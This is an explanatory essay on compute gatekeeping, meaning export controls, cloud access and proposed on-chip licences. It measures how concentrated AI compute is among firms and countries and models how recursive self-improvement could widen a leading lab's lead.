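# Compute Gatekeeping and the Concentration of Power Without It

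## What compute gatekeeping is, and the case made for it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Compute gatekeeping is the practice of deciding who may buy, rent or use large amounts of it, and on what conditions. Developers train a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, which for the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Serving millions of users takes many more. A handful of firms design, make and rent out these chips, and a few governments can tell those firms whom to turn away. A gatekeeper is any firm or state whose refusal can keep others from getting large amounts of compute.

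Governments already use this position, mostly against rival states, and researchers have proposed using it to restrain dangerous AI projects as well. Critics object that whoever can refuse chips can decide who gets to build a very important technology. Defenders answer that without such controls, even more power would go to whichever company or state first builds transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The dispute is therefore over whether power would be more concentrated with these controls or without them.

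### Why chips and not data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of why compute is a good point of control. AI development needs three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and skilled people to combine them. Compute differs from the rest in four ways.

Compute is detectable. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips and their servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, before any cooling or networking. Buildings of this kind need permits, power lines and up to several billion dollars. But a satellite image can show a data centre without showing what its owner computes there, and a determined state could put one underground.

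Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. And a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. A published algorithm has neither property. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas researchers' talent has no comparable unit. Measuring compute in operations allowed a US executive order of October 2023 to set a reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, an amount that Sastry and colleagues priced at about $100 million or more from a cloud provider at the time.

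Finally, the chip industry is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. They compare this with nuclear technology, where each of the dual-use goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

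Their ratings of the inputs, and of the finished model, are these:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the judgements of people who favour looking at compute, not measurements, but the low score for detecting a trained model explains much of the interest in chips. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, and a thief or a careless developer can put its parameters on the internet. A regulator has little left to control after that, whereas during training the project is still large and in one place.

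### Four gates

The gate furthest upstream is chipmaking. ASML can decline to sell or service a machine, TSMC can decline to fabricate a design, and governments with authority over them can order either refusal. A refusal works slowly, because existing chips keep running while the target loses the means to make better ones. It also gives the target a strong reason to develop its own tools, although extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Refusals can also be partial. An earlier text of the Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment for China, would have stopped firms like ASML from maintaining certain machines already in use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version before Congress in December 2026 allows this maintenance with US permission.

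Export licences are the form of compute gatekeeping that states use most. A government requires a licence to export certain chips and then refuses to grant it. In the United States the Commerce Department can do this without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most AI-relevant chips and the equipment for making them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau extended the controls to remote access through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Licensing officers judge the buyer and the destination because no government can reliably see what a buyer computes later, so a refusal blocks hospitals as well as weapons laboratories.

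Most AI developers rent their chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, dominate the rental market outside China. Cloud rental is the most flexible of the gates. The provider can turn a customer away, cap the customer's usage, ask for an audit of the model first, or cut off access partway through. Sastry and colleagues do not want the provider to make these decisions alone, because it earns money by accepting customers. They want a public authority to set the conditions and the provider to carry them out. This gate does not apply to companies that own their data centres, such as Meta and Google.

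Licences built into the chip remain a proposal. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, a small co-processor on the chip holds a cryptographically signed certificate, which a regulator renews from time to time. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. A stronger variant would let chips begin a large training run only after several parties have each signed for it, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Such controls are attractive because they stay with the chip wherever it goes and can target one kind of use. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) discusses a cruder device with a similar purpose, a chip with fast connections to only a few other chips, so that no buyer could assemble a big training cluster. No such chip existed when the paper was written, and Sastry and colleagues call hardware enforcement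 of this sort "highly speculative".

Location tracking is more modest and already in use. Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during US government inspections. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 processors so far. The Chip Security Act would make a mechanism like this compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was on its way into the annual US defence bill but was not yet law. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would accept even periodic on-site audits. Tracking only shows where a chip is, so officials still need one of the other gates to act on that information.

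### The charge against the gatekeepers

Part of the charge concerns power that exists without any new law. In *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 guide from the AI Now Institute, Vipra and West describe compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They argue that scarcity gives TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies market power, and that a start-up that wants to build large models has to make a deal with a big technology firm or one of its partners. On this view, private companies already control access to compute, and do so for profit. Vipra and West worry most that firms with compute gain political as well as economic power from it.

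The other part concerns what happens when governments add powers of their own, and Sastry and colleagues discuss the objections to this at some length. More central authority over large concentrations of compute means more central control over a resource on which economies and politics increasingly depend. Companies may try to capture the regulator, and an intruder could use a remote off-switch too. Centralised power has also entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions in the past. They also write that control over computation is at present "fairly widely distributed", which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the chip industry. In a footnote, they concede that this is not true of the supply chain, but add that compute providers do not seem to use their position for political ends, though perhaps they will.

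They propose five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. This costs little, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.
- Use privacy-preserving methods, so that a regulator learns whether a computation complied with the rules and nothing else.
- Keep controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards.
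- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write limits into law, both on what regulators may demand and on how they decide, with judicial review, inspectors general and protection for whistleblowers.

These measures partly answer the charge. They narrow what a regulator may do and give people inside the country some means of redress. They do much less for a foreign buyer without an export licence, and they barely limit the discretion of Nvidia or a hyperscaler over its own customers. Several of the nineteen co-authors who proposed them were employees of OpenAI, a company with an obvious interest in who gets compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points this out and calls suspicion on that account healthy.

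### The reply in four premises

Sastry and colleagues defend controls on compute mainly as a way to prevent very large harms: a government could see who is training what, steer capacity towards safer projects and enforce its rules. The reply to the charge about power is a separate argument. It grants that gatekeepers have power and holds that the alternative is worse. Written out, it needs four premises:

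1. The first holder of transformative AI gains great power.
2. Without gates, some company or state gets there with a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others together.
3. Gates prevent that lead or shrink it.
4. The power of the gatekeepers is divided, and is less dangerous than the power it holds back.

Each of them can be false while the other three are true.

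Highly capable AI may not give whoever controls it great power. A system that does the work of a million engineers could still be delayed by the need for factories, electricity and permits, and better software does not make a nuclear-armed rival easy to coerce.

It is also possible that the first holder would become very powerful if it went without rivals for long enough, but that rivals catch up too soon. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of any given level of capability every year, so other developers can reach last year's frontier for less. Sastry and colleagues still expect the most capable models to stay with a small number of developers for as long as extra compute keeps producing gains. These claims can both be true. The argument depends on how long the gap lasts, and in particular on whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that then speeds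 up the next round, lengthens the gap faster than rivals can close it. Answering that question requires a growth model.

The premise about shrinking the lead seems the most open to challenge of the four. Buyers evade controls by smuggling chips, using chips just below the legal limit or renting compute abroad. Even controls that work as intended could lengthen the lead. An export ban slows the country it targets but not the leader at home, who pulls further ahead when the runner-up slows down. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among those who have compute as a drawback of denying it to others. Controls can shrink a lead only if some gatekeeper is able and willing to refuse the leader compute.

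The hopeful case is distributed gatekeeping, in which several firms and states can each refuse access to compute and none can direct the others. In practice, these powers may not be separate. One government may be able to give orders to most of the firms, or a gatekeeper may itself be a frontier developer, a company or state project that trains some of the most capable models in existence. Google, for example, both rents out compute and builds such models. Giving many parties a veto also doesn't necessarily create a balance of power. Sastry and colleagues observe that the scheme with several signatures would stop a lone actor from taking a reckless step, but would also give enormous power to every party with a veto.

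The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first holder gains little power, or rivals catch up quickly, the gates protect against a danger that never existed, and their drawbacks remain. If the gates fail to shrink the lead, the world gets both a dominant developer and powerful gatekeepers. If one government controls all the gates, they may well hold back the leading laboratory, but the choice is then between concentrating power in a laboratory and concentrating it in that government.

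### What "without gatekeeping" means

The reply compares gates with their absence, and at least three different worlds could go by that name.

In an unregulated market, states lift their controls and let anyone buy what they can pay for, but chip designers and cloud firms still choose their customers when supply is short. Vipra and West cite reports from 2023 that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware. Lifting the controls ends only the government's part in gatekeeping, including any safeguards that came with it.

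A national project is close to the opposite, because one state gathers chips, money and researchers into a single programme that it directs, and a single power of refusal replaces the separate ones. Sastry and colleagues consider an international version, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, in which many states would fund a joint project and could pause it when a member had serious safety concerns. They warn that even this centralisation could, in the worst case, help an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. A national project carries the same danger, without other member states that could object.

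The third possibility is wide diffusion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A moderately skilled user can then skip the expense of training and avoid every control that works by limiting large training runs. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, where knowing the design has often not been enough to build one. But releasing a model does not distribute the compute needed to run it. Most AI compute already goes into running models rather than training them, so even if everyone had the same model, the owner of the most chips could run the most copies.

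## How to measure concentrated power

Whether gates would leave the world with more concentrated power or less depends on what counts as power. People debating this tend to conflate the power to act, the power to block, and the character of whoever holds either.

### Acting, blocking and the kind of holder

A company or state has the power to act when it has the compute and the models to do something itself, such as training a better model or running millions of copies of an existing one on weapons design or propaganda. It doesn't need to own the chips; OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all of theirs.

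The power to block is the ability to refuse others. TSMC has a great deal of it because it fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If TSMC refused a customer, the customer would lose its supply, but TSMC would not gain a model or anything else it could use to dominate others. A blocker can gain something like that only by bargaining. For example, a government could license a shipment of chips on condition that its intelligence services get access to the resulting models. Such bargaining weakens the argument for gates, which relies on the power to refuse being less dangerous than the power to dominate.

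How concentrated power is does not depend on whether its holder is a democracy or an autocracy. Someone may sensibly prefer that an elected government control three-quarters of the world's compute rather than share control equally with a dictatorship. That preference can rest on how the government will treat people and whether it will stay democratic with so much power, but not on power being more widely spread, because it would be more concentrated. People in other countries also could not vote that government out. Calling its power "distributed" because it holds elections would decide by definition which arrangement is less concentrated, when the comparison is supposed to find that out.

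### Two formulas

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which economists use for markets. Take each holder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index H is 1 when one holder has everything and close to 0 when many holders have a little each. Its inverse, the effective number N = 1/H, is easier to picture because it is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same concentration. Four holders with 25% each give H = 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so N = 4. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, H = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and N is about 1.9, so compute is about as concentrated as it would be with two equal holders.

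Data on AI compute are patchy, but small holders add very little to H, the sum of squared shares. If a thousand owners split 29% of the total evenly, together they add less than 0.0001. Someone who knows only the large shares can therefore ignore the rest and still get a ceiling on the effective number of holders. H also depends on who counts as a separate holder. When two holders with shares a and b start to act as one, H rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

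### Who owns the chips

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software, and works better for training models than for running them.

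Epoch AI calculated that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, most of it in chips Google designed itself.

Suppose that the other four hyperscalers divide their 46% equally, at 11.5% each, and that the remaining 29% belongs to a multitude of small owners. Then

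H = 0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.0625 + 0.0529 = 0.1154, and N ≈ 8.7.

This is the highest N could be, since both assumptions make ownership look as dispersed as possible. If a second firm matched Google and the other three had 7% each, N would fall to about 7.2. If the four stayed equal but ten owners of the same size held the remaining 29%, N would be about 8.1. Across these cases, ownership of the world's AI compute is about as concentrated as it would be among seven to nine equal firms, which is less concentrated than many ordinary industries.

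The inputs are estimates. Nvidia does not publish what each customer bought. It has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among firms using analysts' estimates and the firms' own capital spending. Epoch AI's data page has the 71% and 63% above, but its newsletter rounded them to "about two-thirds" and about 60%. Using two-thirds would put the ceiling at 9.4, which is not an important difference. The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising, since Nvidia's growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mainly from other customers.

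Further up the supply chain there are fewer holders. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count, so the effective number of chip designers is at most 2.8. The effective number of firms that fabricate leading AI chips is close to 1. These low numbers describe the power to block others, which shares measure only roughly. A firm with modest sales can stop an entire industry if nobody else makes its product, and when several firms each have a veto, their power does not add up as shares do.

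### Counting by country

Compute is far more concentrated by country. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's GPU (graphics processor) clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. These shares give H = 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.585 and an effective number of 1.7.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published newer estimates of where chips have gone since 2022, based on customs records and China's domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the result as 72% of compute going to the United States and about 10% to China. *Chart of the Week*, from the investment publisher Banyan Hill, breaks the American share down by year.

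| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 1.7 |
| New compute, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | 1.9 |
| New compute in each year from 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% | no yearly figure | 2.5–2.8 |
| New compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | no half-year figure | 1.6 |

The cluster data and the customs data measure different things, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 does not mean that compute has spread out since 2025. In the customs data, new compute became more concentrated, with the American share rising to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

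China's share depends heavily on the method. Over the same period China received 18% of AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, since its chips are weaker on average. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which left out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in gigawatts of electric power and gets about 11%. Older chips draw more power for the same work, so measuring in gigawatts raises the share of a country that relies on them.

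The omissions are substantial. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the compute China has, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count everything, including smuggled and rented chips. Two ChinaTalk writers worked separately, one from chip supply and the other from the compute Chinese models require. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they were confident of that figure only to within a factor of ten.

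With the American share at 72%, raising China's from 5% to 15% only lowers the effective number, N, from 1.92 to 1.85. That increase would still matter a great deal for China's power to act. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese developers had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in rented clusters abroad that were suitable for training the most advanced models. Anthropic used about that much for everything at the end of 2025. A country can therefore have enough compute for a serious frontier developer and still have little effect on N.

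The gap between 8.7 holders and fewer than two comes mostly from whether companies or countries are counted as holders. If the five hyperscalers were under one command, their part of H would be 0.71² = 0.504, and the effective number of holders would fall from 8.7 to about 2.0 with every chip still in the same place. The country figure therefore depends on a political assumption that a government can direct the companies based on its territory. It is the right figure if the US government can do so whenever it likes, but the firm figure is closer to the truth if the companies can refuse or win in court.

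Geography is an imperfect guide to control in other ways too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, warns that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, because customers can access many of these machines through the cloud. American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data attribute rented compute to its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute the companies that rent it have. It covers five developers, all American, and counts the compute each used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

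| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | itself |

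OpenAI is probably at the top of this table, though it owns very little of the hardware. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but it rents out a large part of it and needs more of it for search, advertising and other products. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and its frontier lab used less than half of that. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has published the electric power of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

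Among these five, the effective number is about 4.5. With the other companies' figures held at their medians, it stays between 4.1 and 4.5 for any Google DeepMind figure within its interval. So the group of companies best able to build transformative AI is smaller than the group that owns the chips.

Use of all compute, though, looks quite dispersed. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers together used a little over 6 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller. If all other users are treated as tiny, the effective number of users is about 31 for the larger total and 17 for the smaller.

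These last two numbers make the market look less concentrated than it is, because they are calculated as if thousands of independent users owned the remaining compute. Much of that compute is used to recommend videos and select advertisements, and a good part of this belongs to Google and Meta, which could reassign it to their own laboratories. For a question about transformative AI, 4.5 seems the more useful figure, though it leaves out every Chinese developer.

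Using compute roughly corresponds to having the power to act, and owning it to having the power to block, because an owner can decline to renew a lease. The match is loose because some use is outside a developer's control. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Counting that compute would add perhaps a quarter to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI does not control it. Companies can also rent compute from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips would correctly appear under Anthropic in a table of users and under xAI in a table of owners. If the two companies fell out, the table of owners would better predict what happened next.

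### What shares leave out

Compute is only part of the power to act. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its training data was selected more carefully. A developer's share of chips can therefore understate or overstate what it can do, depending on how good its methods are.

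The effective number also doesn't show how few holders would have to combine to overpower everyone else. It is 4.0 when four holders have 25% each, and 3.8 when one holder has 51% and the rest is scattered. Yet three of the four equal holders must combine to get a majority, while the holder with 51% already has one. On the ownership figures above, if the other four hyperscalers have equal shares, Google and two of them hold 48% and need a fourth firm to pass half. When the shares are counted by country, the United States has more than half by itself.

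Half of all compute is only a proxy for the share a coalition would need to impose its will. The real threshold might be lower if AI makes attack much easier than defence or if the other side cannot coordinate. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it might be so high that no amount of compute is enough. Anyone who says that a future contains a decisive lead should state the threshold they are using.

Shares of compute are also specific to a date, and they quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is two-fifths of all the compute Google had owned nine months earlier, although some of those chips may have gone to other companies.

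Small differences in growth rates also compound. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This may never happen, because the chip industry would have to keep up. But in this scenario, a single measurement in the first year would have looked reassuring.

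How long a company or state stays dominant can matter more than how dominant it becomes. A company with 60% of the relevant compute for six months, after which competitors catch up, may do less harm than one with 40% for twenty years. The exception is a company that can use those six months to make its position permanent, for example by disabling its rivals' projects or taking over the agencies that regulate it. Duration and reversibility should therefore be assessed separately. A government can repeal an export ban, though the firms it protects will lobby against repeal, but it is harder to reverse the victory of a state that has used its lead to disarm the others.

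Finally, someone may be able to remove the holder. Voters can remove a government, shareholders can replace a board, and a court can strike down a licensing rule. None of these helps a person who lives abroad and owns no shares, and even at home the formal rules may not show who actually decides. A company's board formally chooses its chief executive, but according to ChinaTalk, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after he stepped down in 2026 during a scandal over diverted chips.

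### A checklist for comparing two futures

A fair comparison of the world with compute gatekeeping and the world without it uses the same questions, year, unit, and rule for deciding who counts as one holder of power.

1. Who can act? List the developers able to build the most capable models, with the compute each uses, and work out the effective number. Do it again with each laboratory credited with its parent company's chips.
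2. Who can block? Name every firm or state whose refusal the others could not get around, and anyone who can order it to refuse.
3. Which holders really move together? Merge those that answer to the same government or owner, and see how far the effective number falls.
4. What is the smallest coalition that could overpower all the rest, and what threshold does that answer assume?
5. How long would the leading position last if nobody did anything about it?
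6. Could the others undo it afterwards, and with what means?
7. Who could remove the holder, by what procedure, and has anyone ever used it against the holder's wishes?
8. Is the holder a democracy, an autocracy or a company? Record this separately, so that a preference for one kind of holder does not pass for evidence that power is spread out.

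## How power could pool in the first lab or state without controls

With compute spread as it is now, no company is close to a decisive lead. The case for gates assumes that recursive self-improvement could quickly turn a small lead into a large one, and that the leader would then use its better AI to gain power over everyone else. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, but his claim is precise enough to write as an equation.

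### Growth when AI does the research

Better software lets a developer do more with the same chips. The compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Economists have a standard equation for how research effort produces improvements of this kind:

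dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since ten researchers working side by side rarely achieve ten times as much as one. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, and a larger β means that each further improvement takes more work.

While people do the research, research effort (R) grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does the research, R rises with software efficiency (A), because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come sooner if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is less than 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly. The ratio is also the number of times software efficiency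 doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson gave a simple example of how progress could speed up or slow down when AI does the research. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which together double the efficiency of its software, so two copies can now run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, and progress has sped up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed.

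When λ exceeds β, A reaches infinity in the equation at a finite date T, but real software has limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after AI fully automates AI research. In their model, λ/β falls steadily as software approaches that limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

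### What a three-month lead is worth

If two laboratories follow the same path three months apart, the leader's advantage is whatever it gained in the last three months. If software doubles every four months, that advantage stays at a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, for as long as the trend lasts.

Now let growth accelerate along the curve A = 1/(T−t), with time in months. The leader's software divided by the follower's is (T−t+3)/(T−t):

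| Months before T | Leader's software relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| ¼ | 13 |

A year before T, the gap is smaller than under steady growth because software on this curve still takes six months to double. Anyone who measured the gap then would have found little to worry about. The follower stays three months behind throughout, but the gap widens as T approaches because software improves more in those three months.

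This curve is an extreme case because it requires λ−β to equal 1, which means ideas never get harder to find and researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is only slightly above β, growth looks almost exponential for a long time.

A large gap can open even if progress doesn't accelerate without limit. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster, which cuts the doubling time from three months to about eleven days. A laboratory that automated its research three months before its rival would have time for eight doublings, a 256-fold gain that would take two years at the recent pace. At their median values, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before, so nearly all of the gap comes from the initial jump. The size of that jump depends on their definition of full automation, in which 30 AI systems, each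 thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each researcher. If automation happens gradually, the follower also speeds up before the leader has finished automating, and the gap is smaller.

A lead shrinks when growth slows. If the doubling time rises from four months to twelve, a developer three months ahead leads by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. The lead also shrinks if the follower copies or steals the leader's methods, and observed leads between developers have changed over time.

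### Estimates of λ/β

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates can be roughly estimated from history. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected results from several fields. Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition gave 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Computer chess gave 0.8, and programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle gave 3.5. After allowing for improvements that efficiency data miss, Eth and Davidson settled on a best guess of about 1 to 4.

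Davidson and Houlden's later figure of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They also started from the 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones, then raised it to 4 to allow for fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to find new tricks for, and finally to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. Each step is defensible but could easily be wrong by enough to move the result across 1. They give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after automation, but this is just the share of their assumed range, 0.4 to 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, that lies above 1.

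*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published figures, including those from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | several fields of software |
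| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | image recognition, with adjustments |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | image recognition |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | compute needed for a fixed level of performance |

Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The central estimates tend to point towards acceleration, but the evidence is weak, and some of these figures are based on the same data.

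Tadepalli also argues that the ratio is incomplete, because the standard equation assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes between efficiency (research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans hold up the research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

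Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that models can complete half the time, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. This puts the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the 1 needed, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table. When Tadepalli repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

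A dangerous lead would still be possible if λ/β were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a ratio of 0.9 and an initial doubling time of three days, software would double 30 times in the first year, compared with about six times a year when they wrote. Progress would then slow, but a laboratory that reached this stage a few months early would have most of the gains before its rival started.

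### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and a million AI researchers would have to share any fixed stock of chips. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments well enough for research to keep growing. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one limits progress.

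Whitfill and Wu worked out how this affects the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is 1, the condition is stricter because λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

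They estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and how far the companies shifted from people to chips shows how well one replaces the other. The estimate was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the best models, because findings from small models may not hold for large ones. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

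The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu took a 2024 figure for OpenAI, one part research compute to three parts training compute, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in the ratio's level would have little effect, but a change in the ratio over time could distort both estimates, especially the one based on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

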